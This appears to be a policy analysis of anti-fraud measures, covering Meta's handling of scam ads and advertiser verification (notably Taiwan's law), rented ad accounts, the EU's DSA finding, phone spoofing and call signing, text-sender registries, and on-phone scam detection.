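When Ruth opens Facebook, the platform auctions the next ad space in her feed. In a simplified version, each ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance that Ruth will respond, and the ad with the highest score wins. The prediction depends partly on what she has clicked before. Meta's staff noted that people who click on scam ads are therefore likely to see more of them. Once Ruth has clicked on Alder Trade's video, the next fake investment firm can reach her more easily, even if it knows nothing about her.

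The platform can reject an ad during review, or remove it later after a complaint or a second automated check. Later removal often does little good. *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* (Auer, Müller-Naendrup and Trell, 2025), a study for Austria's media regulator, found 634,000 fraudulent or problematic ads within three months. About 71% promoted online gambling, and 83,000 promoted investment fraud. Meta had already removed 62% of the ads before the researchers collected them. But the ads tended to run for only a few days or hours, and together they had generated a billion impressions across the EU.

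### The threshold for a ban

Before the auction, Meta's systems estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to Reuters, Meta bans the advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. By the earlier rule of thumb for refusals, that threshold is right only if banning an honest business does 19 times as much harm as leaving a scammer alone.

Leaving likely scammers alone is hard to defend for investment fraud. Suppose a detection system gives each of 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being a scammer, and its estimates are accurate. Banning none of them spares 200 honest businesses a wrongful ban but lets 800 scammers keep advertising. A wrongly banned business may lose some sales while it appeals, but a single scam victim can lose their life savings.

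The threshold makes more sense as a way of protecting Meta's revenue, because users bear the cost of the scams it misses. In early 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of its revenue over six months, or about $135 million. That allowance included revenue lost from blocking honest ads by mistake. Another document put Meta's income from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a public figure or brand, at $3.5 billion every six months. The team could therefore have eliminated less than 4% of that income. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

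Meta charges advertisers more if it suspects them of fraud but isn't sure enough to ban them. Stone said that tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The penalty is probably least effective against the scams that take the most from each victim. The larger network in the Scam Empire leak took in about $640 and paid affiliates about $70 for every person who signed up, so it could have afforded much more expensive ads, unlike a fake shop selling $40 handbags.

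Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that tougher enforcement works only while it continues. In 2024, Meta estimated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

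### What verification checks

Advertiser verification varies by country. In Thailand, advertisers that meet Meta's risk criteria must verify who benefits from their ads and who pays for them, and users can then see both names (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). In India, Meta requires anyone advertising investments to provide their securities regulator registration, or to verify an identity or business if they are exempt (Meta, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India*). Taiwan lets platforms choose a method that suits the advertiser's risk, such as a digital signature, a one-time password or a match with a bank account, according to the law firm Winkler Partners (*Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*).

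A one-time password shows only that someone controls a phone number or email address. A bank account match is stronger evidence because a bank has usually checked who owns the account. The Indian check is the most useful against Alder Trade, which has no license to sell investments. An ordinary identity check would not reveal the missing license, and a scammer with a real passport could pass it.

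Even so, identity checks make it harder for a banned advertiser to open another account. Meta's own analysis in 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illegal goods or "low quality" products. Stone said the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open.

Publishing an advertiser's name achieves little if nobody checks it. EU law requires large platforms to disclose who paid for each ad, but Auer and colleagues found that advertisers on Meta could enter anything in the "payer" field. Some fraudulent ads listed random digits or "facebook" as the payer.

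### Taiwan's verification law

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators also wanted Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. They gave Meta more time when it asked, but were still dissatisfied months later. In 2024, Taiwan passed a broader law that required large platforms to verify all advertisers from January 1, 2025. The law covers Meta, Google, TikTok and the messaging company LINE.

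Meta's staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits there, so leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

The fines Taiwan actually imposed were much smaller, totaling about $590,000 for four violations in 2025, little more than three of the threatened fines. The largest was NT$15 million (about $513,000) for failing to disclose who was behind ads, according to Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues*. Taiwan later fined Meta NT$2.5 million for taking more than 24 hours to remove false ads that Taipei's city government had reported (Taipei Times, 2025). Before the law, Meta had estimated that 18% of its annual advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million, broke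 its rules. The law seems to have worked because Meta expected a large penalty for each ad.

Estimates of the decline in scam ads vary widely. The last two rows of the table come from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026), and the two rows above them come from the ministry's earlier statement to Reuters.

| Source | What it measured | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's internal tests | Scam ads immediately after verification, in markets that required it | Up to 29% |
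| Ministry, 2025 | Investment scam ads, over about a year | 96% |
| Ministry, 2025 | Ads impersonating someone, over about a year | 94% |
| Ministry, 2026 | High-risk investment ads, from 77,484 in the peak week of 2024 to about 388 a week in June 2026 | 99% |
| Ministry, 2026 | Impersonation ads, from 38,139 in the peak week of 2024 to about 670 a week in June 2026 | 98% |

Several differences could explain the gap. Meta tested the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general. The ministry tracked two types of ad over a longer period in which Taiwan also introduced fines, a public reporting website, its own AI system for scanning ads, and a 24-hour removal deadline. Its 2026 figures also use the worst week of 2024 as the baseline, which makes the fall look larger than it would against a typical week. The 2025 figures probably come from the same scans, but the ministry didn't explain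 how it calculated them.

Scammers may also have learned to avoid the scans, for example by changing their wording. Platforms can affect such counts too. In Japan, Meta identified the keywords and celebrity names people used to find scam ads in its public Ad Library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious ads. Staff wrote that this made scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone replied that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on Meta's platforms, because Meta removed the ads from both. That is true of the ads Meta deleted, but the same searches would then miss many of the scam ads that remained. There is no evidence that Meta did this in Taiwan.

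Other Taiwanese figures are less encouraging than the ministry's. Taiwan's financial regulator counted 23,330 reports of scam ads on Meta and Google in the first five months of 2025, 7.1% more than a year earlier, according to 陳 (2025) of the financial news site cnyes. People may have become more willing to report scams, so the number of ads may not have risen. Meta says it removed about 3.1 million scam ads in Taiwan between January and mid-July 2026, or almost 480,000 a month, up from about 355,000 a month between March 2024 and the end of 2025. Better detection could explain the increase, but scammers were still trying to advertise in Taiwan.

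The 29% figure is the better guide to what verification achieves by itself, at least at first, since the effect might grow as banned advertisers run out of identities. But 29% is the highest result Meta found, and it is a gross figure.

### Where the blocked ads went

Suppose Alder Trade sets aside $10,000 for a campaign in Taiwan, Australia and Canada. If Meta stops the ads in Taiwan because Alder Trade hasn't verified its identity, Meta's software spends more of the budget in Australia and Canada. The platform therefore moves the scam automatically, whereas spammers had to switch to another domain ending themselves when China tightened its rules for .cn domains.

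Meta's staff saw scam advertising shift to other countries after Taiwan's rules took effect. A March 2025 document described the revenue as "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and said "this would go for harm as well". Another analysis concluded that scammers would shift their harm to other countries if only one required verification. Notes prepared for Zuckerberg made the same point and warned that regulators in those countries might then crack down too. Reuters couldn't establish whether Zuckerberg saw the notes.

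Meta recovered much of the revenue it had lost in Taiwan, but Reuters doesn't give the exact share, so we can't calculate the net reduction. If two-thirds of the harm moved abroad, for example, a 29% gross reduction would become a net reduction of about 10%. The share of harm that moved abroad could be lower than the share of revenue Meta recovered, because some of the extra ads would go to people who had already seen and ignored the scam.

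Meta could prevent some of this displacement without verifying every advertiser worldwide. It could pause a whole campaign if the advertiser fails to verify its identity for any target country. Honest advertisers who didn't want to complete the check could drop Taiwan from the campaign. Scammers could do the same, so this would mainly stop Meta's software from automatically shifting their ad spending to other countries.

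Some fraud within Taiwan also seems to have moved from ads to ordinary posts. King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, cites police figures showing that losses to scams using online posts and single-page shops rose 733% and the number of cases rose 56%, over a period the article doesn't specify. Advertiser verification doesn't address scams in unpaid posts and messages. Meta's staff estimated in 2024 that users encountered 22 billion such scam attempts a day, compared with 15 billion scam ads.

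### The cost of verifying every advertiser

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The documents indicate that Meta could have introduced universal verification in any country within six weeks. In 2024, staff discussed committing to it voluntarily and planned an announcement, but the company's leadership changed its mind. Meta adopted what the documents call a "reactive only" stance, accepting universal verification only where the law required it.

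The $2 billion would pay for checks, while much of the lost revenue would be money from scammers, which Meta shouldn't be taking anyway. Meta had projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. Stone called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it. For the public, the main harm would be to honest businesses that fail the check or don't bother with it, and Reuters reports no estimate of that harm.

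The $2 billion is also hard to reconcile with the price of verifying an advertiser. A company that does this for Google told Meta it would charge at least $20 per advertiser. At $20, $2 billion would pay for 100 million verifications, so Meta was probably including other expenses. Stone said Meta rejected the company because its process took too long, regardless of the cost.

Stone also said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". The 29% result gives this view some support. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and pointed to a 50% drop in user reports of scams over a year. That drop is encouraging, but it is reliable evidence of fewer scams only if users kept reporting what they saw. In 2023, staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, and people who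 expect to be ignored may stop reporting.

Meta has since expanded verification. In March 2026, it set a target of getting 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year, up from 70%, according to PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams across Facebook, WhatsApp* (2026). Meta says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses. Advertisers may have to verify depending on where their ads run, what they promote and whether they have broken the rules before, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*.

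However, a share of revenue is a poor measure of protection because large advertisers can raise it without affecting scams. In 2024, the retailers Shein and Temu alone spent a combined $17 million a day on Meta's platforms, almost 4% of its revenue, and the documents didn't describe them as a source of fraud. Leaving low-risk advertisers unverified is sensible if Meta identifies them correctly, but otherwise scammers will try to look like small local businesses.

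### Ad software that improves a scam

In November 2025, Horwitz tested Meta's defenses by placing ads for a fictional cryptocurrency business. The ads showed money raining down on a man at his computer and asked viewers whether they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year.

Meta's Advantage+ software then used AI to suggest ten variants of the ad. Some showed AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", although Horwitz had no system and had carefully avoided false claims. Meta suggested that Horwitz approve all ten. Its software would then test them and spend more on the best performers. Horwitz declined and ran the original ads.

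More than 20,000 people saw Horwitz's test ads, and over three dozen got in touch. At the planned budget of about $300, each inquiry would have cost about $8. The leaked network paid affiliates about $70 per sign-up, though a sign-up is worth more than an inquiry. This was a single test with real viewers but no actual scam, so it doesn't show how many people would have sent money.

The software could write a scammer's ad for free, then show different versions to real people to find the most persuasive one. Any chatbot could write the versions, but only the platform can test them on so many people. Zuckerberg has talked about testing 4,000 versions of an ad. According to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains*, 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads by July 2026, so most people who use these tools are presumably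 honest.

Meta had the ad, the landing page, the account and the list of target countries, whereas a chatbot used to polish a sales pitch may have no information about the seller, so missing context is a weak excuse here. Meta could have blocked its software from writing variants for any investment ad until the advertiser showed a license. Such a rule would affect relatively few honest businesses and wouldn't depend on guessing anyone's intent.

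### Rented and stolen accounts

Horwitz used accounts rented from intermediaries. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, which recruit smaller agencies and share accounts with them. Horwitz told three of these smaller agencies, two of them based outside China, that the ads would break Meta's rules, and all three agreed to help for a slightly higher commission. Each account cost $30 or less to set up, payable in cryptocurrency.

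Renting an account also protected ads from quick removal. When Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of the large agencies' accounts, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days. Ads from ordinary accounts often came down immediately, as Horwitz confirmed in an earlier test. But Meta's system did not let Horwitz target Taiwan or Singapore, which also require verification. This is a small piece of evidence that their rules work even against rented accounts. After Reuters contacted Meta, the company deleted its directory of recommended agencies and said it was reviewing the program.

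Verifying the account holder doesn't help if someone else is placing the ads. To address this, Taiwan's law requires platforms to verify both the advertiser and whoever is paying. In April 2026, Meta told agencies not to combine several advertisers in one ad account without approval (Medina, 2026, *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions*). Separate accounts should make it easier to ban a scammer without cutting off an agency's honest clients.

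An agency that earns commission on everything its clients spend has little reason to investigate them. Rob Leathern, a former Facebook executive, suggests cutting ties with agencies whose clients break the rules too often (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Meta began paying lower commissions to such agencies in 2025. But when staff found in May that accounts with partner protections were responsible for most of a sample of $28 million in rule-breaking ads, a colleague said Meta wouldn't punish the agencies because "the revenue impact is too high".

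Shell companies pose a similar problem. Meta found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deception. Reuters tried to visit the company's listed headquarters and found that the address didn't exist. A basic address check would have caught that, but a scammer can register a shell company at a real address abroad. Consultants hired by Meta also found that Chinese advertisers used AI to forge documents for identity checks.

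A scammer who steals a verified account benefits from a check that its real owner passed. The hijacked Facebook account that Which? found running scam ads shows why platforms also need to watch for sudden changes, such as a dormant account that starts advertising investments. Such accounts can also be hard to shut down. Auer and colleagues saw new ads from pages that Meta had supposedly disabled.

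### Google's verification program

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. In Taiwan, it has accepted financial services ads only from licensed firms since 2022, and it limits how widely new accounts can advertise, according to 劉 (2024), also of cnyes. Google's 90% is a share of advertisers, so it isn't comparable with Meta's 70%, which is a share of revenue.

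Internal documents from Meta, which had no obvious reason to favor a competitor, suggest that scammers find Google harder to use. In April 2025, Meta's staff reviewed online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was "easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". Meta's consultants in China also reported that Google required thorough identity checks.

Taiwan's financial regulator recorded 81,471 reports of scam ads on Meta and 12,772 on Google between April 2023 and May 2025. The difference may be because Meta showed more ads, or because people are more likely to report an ad in their Facebook feed than one beside their search results. None of this evidence separates the effect of advertiser verification from that of Google's other controls. Google introduced verification gradually, so a better test would compare scam ads in countries that got it early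 and countries that got it later.

Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads and suspended 24.9 million accounts in 2025, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported in September 2026, but those totals cover all kinds of violations, not just fraud. Google also said that its AI caught more than 99% of the ads that broke its policies, but that figure can't account for violations Google never discovered.

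### The European Commission's finding against Meta

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The press release, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), describes millions of scam ads that generated billions of impressions in the EU.

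The Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed the tactics that scammers use repeatedly, including AI-made ads in which a public figure appears to have profited from an investment. It also criticized Meta's measures for detecting fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, and its tools for reporting them. The remedies it suggested included advertiser verification, better training for human reviewers, and sharing warning signs with banks.

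Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Stone said that Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025 and caught 92% of them before anyone reported them (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). These figures don't really address the Commission's findings. An ad can reach thousands of people before anyone reports it, and a large number of removals could mean either that Meta is catching most scams or that it is letting scammers submit an enormous number. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026) describes about 5.9 million ads that Meta removed after a Lithuanian organization reported the pages behind them. The organization estimated that these ads had already reached people 2.34 billion times.

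Meta can now examine the evidence and respond before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. That maximum is higher than Meta's estimate of what universal verification would cost in its first year, about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. In 2024, Meta expected penalties for scam ads of no more than $1 billion. An EU requirement would also cover 27 countries, so Meta's software would have fewer places to send the blocked ads.

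## Phone calls and text messages

Once Ruth has given Alder Trade her phone number, the scam moves to texts and calls. Scammers used phone networks in 17% of British APP fraud cases in 2025, but those cases accounted for 28% of the losses, according to *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), a statement by Ofcom, the UK's telecoms regulator. Their average loss was nearly twice that of other APP cases. Regulators rarely record whether a caller used AI, so most available figures cover unwanted calls and texts of every kind, including some marketing.

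### How spoofing works

A phone call carries two numbers. Phone companies use one to identify where the call came from, and the other appears on the recipient's screen. The caller can often choose the second number, sometimes for good reasons. For example, a doctor calling from home may want to show the clinic's number.

The systems that connect calls date from a time when only trusted phone companies used them, so they have no built-in way to check the displayed number. A call may also cross several companies' networks, and each company knows only which one handed it the call. Investigators therefore have to trace a call back to its source one company at a time.

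Scammers spoof local numbers because people are more likely to answer them. In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24% of phone users said they would probably answer an unfamiliar UK mobile number, compared with 17% for a withheld number and 8% for a number with an unfamiliar foreign code.

Businesses can send texts under a name instead of a number. Without a registry of sender names, a sender can enter any name, including a bank's. Phones group messages by sender name, so a scammer's text can appear directly below the bank's real ones.

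### Signed calls

Since June 30, 2021, US rules have required most phone companies to sign calls on their internet-based networks using a standard called STIR/SHAKEN. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecoms regulator, the company that puts a call on the network attaches a digitally signed record containing its name, the caller's number and one of three grades. The recipient's phone company uses a published key to check that the record is genuine. It can then use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

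| Grade | What the signing company claims |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number |
| B | It knows the customer, but can't confirm the right to use the number |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from another network |

The signature proves which company signed the call, but *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) points out that the grade is only that company's claim. Many companies had assigned the wrong grades.

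Even a correct A grade doesn't mean the caller is honest. If Alder Trade rents a local number, its phone company can truthfully report that it knows the customer and that the customer is entitled to use the number. Ruth needs to know whether Alder Trade is a real investment firm, which her phone company can't learn from the signature.

Many calls also lose their signatures when they cross older equipment, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. In the early years of the US rules, companies signed nearly 70% of outgoing internet calls, but only 15–24% of calls arrived with a valid signature. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, found that the seven largest US carriers had reached a signature rate of about 85% for calls between networks, while smaller carriers were still at around 20%. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes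 one proposed fix, which is to send the signature separately over the internet.

The best evidence on how robocallers (people who make automated calls) responded comes from unused phone numbers. Nobody has a reason to call these numbers, so most of the calls they receive are unwanted. *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) analyzed more than 10 million calls to one set of unused US numbers between April 2019 and May 2024. The share of calls that were signed rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% in May 2024. In 2024, roughly half of all the calls had an A grade. Some of these callers may have been lawful telemarketers, but a phone company can't treat an A as a sign that a call is wanted.

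The number of calls fell by between 25% and 50% over the five years. The researchers couldn't attribute the drop to any single cause, and it may not have lasted. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from a US consumer group showing that scam and telemarketing robocalls averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, a six-year high. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls also rose, from 2.09 million in fiscal year 2024 to more than 2.6 million in 2025. But robocall complaints remained well below their 2017 peak (Orrick, *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry*, 2026).

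Altwlkany and colleagues, who work for the communications company Infobip, also monitored unused numbers in many countries between June 2025 and February 2026. They recorded 693 calls per available US number and about four per number elsewhere. Five years after the mandate, Americans were still getting far more of these calls than people in other countries. This doesn't show that signing failed, because the United States might have received even more without it.

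### Tracing calls and cutting off carriers

Signatures can still help investigators find the company that let a call into the network. Prasad and colleagues studied 31 enforcement actions against companies that brought foreign calls into the United States. They matched the recordings in these cases to 5.5% of the calls they had grouped into campaigns, and estimated that about 99% of the targeted campaigns then stopped.

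That result probably overstates the effect of enforcement. The researchers defined a campaign as a set of calls that play nearly the same recording, so a scammer who recorded a new message would appear to have stopped. AI makes new recordings very cheap to produce. Many campaigns are also short-lived even without enforcement. About half of the callback numbers that the researchers found in recorded messages were in use for less than a day.

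Enforcement was also slow. For campaigns that the researchers' phone lines recorded first, the first call in the enforcement records came an average of 387 days later. One campaign, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, spread its calls across ten carriers, so losing one would not have stopped it.

Blocking individual numbers is even less effective because robocallers change them so often. A blocklist built from consumer complaints could have stopped at most 21% of the calls to one set of unused numbers and 12% of the calls to another. Reaching those rates would have required someone to complain about each blocked number before the robocallers used it to call these sets.

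In May 2026, the FCC proposed setting specific requirements for how phone companies vet the companies that pass them calls, and ending some exemptions from signing. It had already tightened the rules for internet phone companies that get numbers directly, because robocallers were using such companies to bypass signing and tracing (FCC (2025)). These measures address the rented-number problem more directly than signatures do. But a banned company can return under another name, and the FCC (2026) has acknowledged that bad actors enter or re-enter the database of companies allowed to pass calls into US networks.

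### Blocking foreign calls that show domestic numbers

A phone company can sometimes detect spoofing without knowing who the caller is. A British landline stays in Britain, so a call from abroad that displays a British landline number is suspicious. The company that brings the call into the country can see that it came from abroad and which number it displays, so it can block the call. It has to allow a few exceptions, such as foreign call centers working for British businesses.

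Ofcom first applied call blocking in 2022, based on the number that identifies a call's origin. Calls from abroad kept displaying UK numbers, so in January 2025 it extended blocking to the number on the recipient's screen. When BT introduced blocking voluntarily, it stopped up to a million calls a day in the first month (Ofcom). Major phone companies now block about 1% of calls entering their networks as suspected scam or nuisance calls.

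The share of phone users who say they receive suspicious calls has fallen modestly. In February 2025, 42% said they had received one in the previous three months (Ofcom (2025)), compared with 37% a year later. The first survey is an imperfect baseline because the new rule had already taken effect and some companies had been blocking calls for years.

The rule exempted UK mobile numbers because British travelers use them to call home from abroad. Ofcom thinks some scammers switched to these numbers. In early 2026, mobile networks told Ofcom that the number of calls arriving from abroad with UK mobile numbers was about six times the number they knew their roaming customers had made.

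The gap suggests a great deal of spoofing, but not every unexplained call was fake, because some businesses use virtual mobile numbers that can place calls from data centers abroad. No comparable count exists from before January 2025, so the sixfold gap can't show how much spoofing moved from landline to mobile numbers. Some probably did, since phone companies reported more foreign calls showing mobile numbers after landline blocking began.

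Other countries check whether the phone is abroad. In Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia, the receiving network can check with the number's home network whether that customer is roaming. If the phone is connected to a mast in Warsaw, a call from overseas showing its number must be fake. In Italy, operators have rejected an average of 7.5 million foreign calls disguised with Italian numbers a day since November 19, 2025, according to Altwlkany and colleagues. This figure doesn't measure how many people were protected, because an autodialer may keep retrying after a call fails.

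Ofcom decided on a simpler measure. From July 15, 2027, phone companies should hide the UK mobile number on calls from abroad that they can't verify. The calls will still go through, so travelers on older foreign networks can call home, but their families will see "withheld" instead of the caller's number.

If people behave as they told Ofcom, the share answering a spoofed call would fall from 24% to 17%, a reduction of about 29%. The real effect could be larger, because a caller with a withheld number may find it harder to pose as a British recruiter. But the measure won't affect calls from genuine UK numbers or calls through apps such as WhatsApp.

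### Registries of text-message senders

A sender registry lets an organization reserve the names it uses for texts. The phone company can check whether a sender has permission to use a reserved name and block the text if not, but it can't confirm that the message is true. The registry also doesn't cover texts sent from ordinary phone numbers.

In December 2021, scammers in Singapore sent texts that appeared in the same thread as genuine messages from OCBC, a large bank, and about 790 customers lost S$13.7 million. The government had been piloting a registry of sender names since August 2021, and it launched a larger voluntary one in March 2022. More than 120 organizations joined within about five months (IMDA (2022)).

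Text scams in Singapore fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to *Enhanced measures against scam SMS*, published by IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator. However, the baseline quarter was probably unusually bad. Texts accounted for 10% of scam reports in 2021 and 8% in the second quarter of 2022. If their share in the baseline quarter was also 10%, total scam reports would have fallen by more than half, but police recorded about a third more scams in 2022 than in 2021.

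Some of the decline was therefore probably a return to normal after the surge. In early 2022, banks had also stopped putting clickable links in texts to customers, which made fake bank texts easier to recognize. The registry probably helped, since it blocked the method used against OCBC's customers, but how much it helped is unclear.

The 64% fall also came before Singapore's stricter rules took effect. Phone companies had to filter suspicious texts from October 31, 2022, and organizations using sender names had to register from January 31, 2023 (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA to implement full SMS Sender ID registration from 31 January 2023* (2022)). Singapore has since made phone companies responsible for some losses when they fail in such duties.

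Australia made its own register mandatory on July 1, 2026, after a voluntary pilot. Phones label texts from unregistered sender names as "Unverified", so recipients still have to decide whether to trust them. Labeling does less harm than blocking to a small business that forgot to register, but people may learn to ignore the label if it often appears on genuine messages. The register is only five months old. A fair test would compare complaints about fake sender names over at least a year, alongside complaints about texts from ordinary numbers and messaging apps.

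The United States has no equivalent of call signing for texts. The FCC declined to require it because the technology was still at an early stage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Texts were the most common way for impostors to contact Americans in 2025.

### Ways around the phone company

A scammer can avoid spoofing controls by using a genuine domestic number. Some operate SIM farms, which are racks of equipment holding many SIM cards, and discard each number when people start reporting it. Others rent numbers from internet phone companies. As with domain names, limiting the number of calls and texts from each new customer may help more than an identity check alone.

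Messaging apps bypass the controls. Messages sent through WhatsApp, iMessage or RCS (the successor to ordinary texting) when encrypted don't pass through the systems that check sender names, and phone companies can't read their contents. Customers of phishing kits such as Lighthouse, described earlier, have sent fake toll and delivery notices this way. Much of the responsibility for stopping these messages therefore falls to the app companies, which can act on reports from recipients.

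It is hard to measure how many scammers changed channels because of text controls. In the Philippines, text scams fell in 2025 while scam calls rose 78% in the third quarter, according to a broadcaster's report cited by Altwlkany and colleagues. Scammers may have moved from texts to calls, but call scams may have been growing anyway. In Singapore, scam cases of all kinds kept rising after registration became mandatory, despite the registry's early success with texts, and reached 51,501 in 2024. They might have risen even faster without the registry. In 2025 they fell to 37,308, the first decline on record (The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026)).

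Portable transmitters, often called SMS blasters, bypass the phone network by imitating a mobile mast. Nearby phones connect to the device because its signal is strong. It then switches them to 2G, an old standard in which phones can't check whether a mast is genuine, and sends them texts under any sender name. Neither a registry nor a text filter can stop these messages, because they never reach the phone company.

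An SMS blaster has to be near its targets, so scammers who switched to one would reach fewer people and take more risk than if they sent texts from another country. In 2025, a London court jailed a man for more than a year for driving one around the city. Phone users can protect themselves by turning off 2G if their phone allows it, but they may then lose service in places that still depend on it.

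### AI voices under US robocall law

US law has restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" since 1991. Callers generally need the recipient's consent to make such calls to a mobile phone. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial, even if it sounds like a real person. The ruling closed off the argument that a conversational AI voice was exempt because it wasn't a recording.

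The ruling followed a case in New Hampshire in January 2024, when thousands of voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls, which displayed the number of a local Democratic Party figure. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, gave them a valid STIR/SHAKEN signature with an A grade, even though the number was false.

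The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more strictly. Kramer's fine was for spoofing under a 2009 law and did not depend on the new ruling, and the calls aimed to influence voters, not to take money. The case is therefore better evidence that regulators can punish a carrier for careless signing than that the AI ruling deters fraud.

Scammers are unlikely to seek consent before calling. Collecting fines is also difficult. The FCC can't sue to collect unpaid fines and has to refer them to the Justice Department, which pursued two of the nine cases referred between January 2018 and November 2023. Neither agency collected any of the robocall penalties imposed in 2023. In 2024, the Justice Department did recover $9.9 million from an Idaho resident over spoofed calls, but many fraudulent callers are abroad, where US authorities have little power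 over them.

The ruling is probably more useful against American companies that sell or carry automated calls. These companies have assets to lose and can't easily claim that an AI voice falls outside the law. A bill before Congress would also require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human. Honest companies would probably comply, which would help customers know when they are talking to an AI, but a call without a disclosure could still use AI.

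### Scam detection during a call

Software on the phone can examine what the caller says, which signatures and number checks don't cover. If Alder Trade's account manager told Ruth to move her savings today and lie to her bank, the software could warn her before she did. This could work even if he called from a real local number with an A grade, and the software wouldn't need to determine whether the voice was AI-generated.

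Google offers a feature of this kind on some Pixel phones. An AI model on the phone checks calls for patterns common in scams and alerts the user with a sound, a vibration and a message on the screen. Google says the analysis stays on the phone and the feature doesn't save the audio or a transcript. It is off by default and doesn't monitor calls with the user's contacts.

The error rate of such features on real calls isn't publicly established, and older research tools addressed a different problem. RoboHalt, for example, talks to a caller before the phone rings and, according to Altwlkany and colleagues, distinguished people from automated callers with 88.7% accuracy. That result is weak evidence about scam detection, since Ruth's account manager is a person and a pharmacy's automated reminder is harmless.

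As with refusals, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. If one call in 100 is a scam, software that catches 90% of scams and flags 1% of honest calls would raise 99 false alarms for every 90 correct ones. That may be acceptable for a warning, because someone who gets a false alarm can hang up and call the organization on a number they trust. It would be much less acceptable for automatic blocking, which could stop a hospital from reaching a patient.

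Call analysis reduces the privacy of both people in the conversation, though only one of them has turned it on. Google's version plays a beep to tell the other person that it is active. Keeping the analysis on the phone avoids creating a central store of private calls, but users still have to trust the manufacturer not to change how it works later. Sending suspicious calls to a company's servers might allow a more capable model to check them, but it would reduce privacy much more.

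The warning may also come too late to persuade someone who already trusts the caller. Account managers tell victims to expect warnings from their banks, and could easily say the same about a phone's alert. They could also move the conversation to a messaging app that the software doesn't monitor. A test on real users should therefore measure how many people end the call and avoid paying, as well as how many scams the software detects.

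## Payments

After Ruth has sent $6,000 to Alder Trade, her chance of getting it back depends largely on how she paid.

If a fraud victim paid by card, her bank can take the money back from the merchant's bank when she disputes the payment, even months later. The merchant's bank bears the loss if the merchant has disappeared, so it has a reason to be careful about which merchants it accepts as customers.

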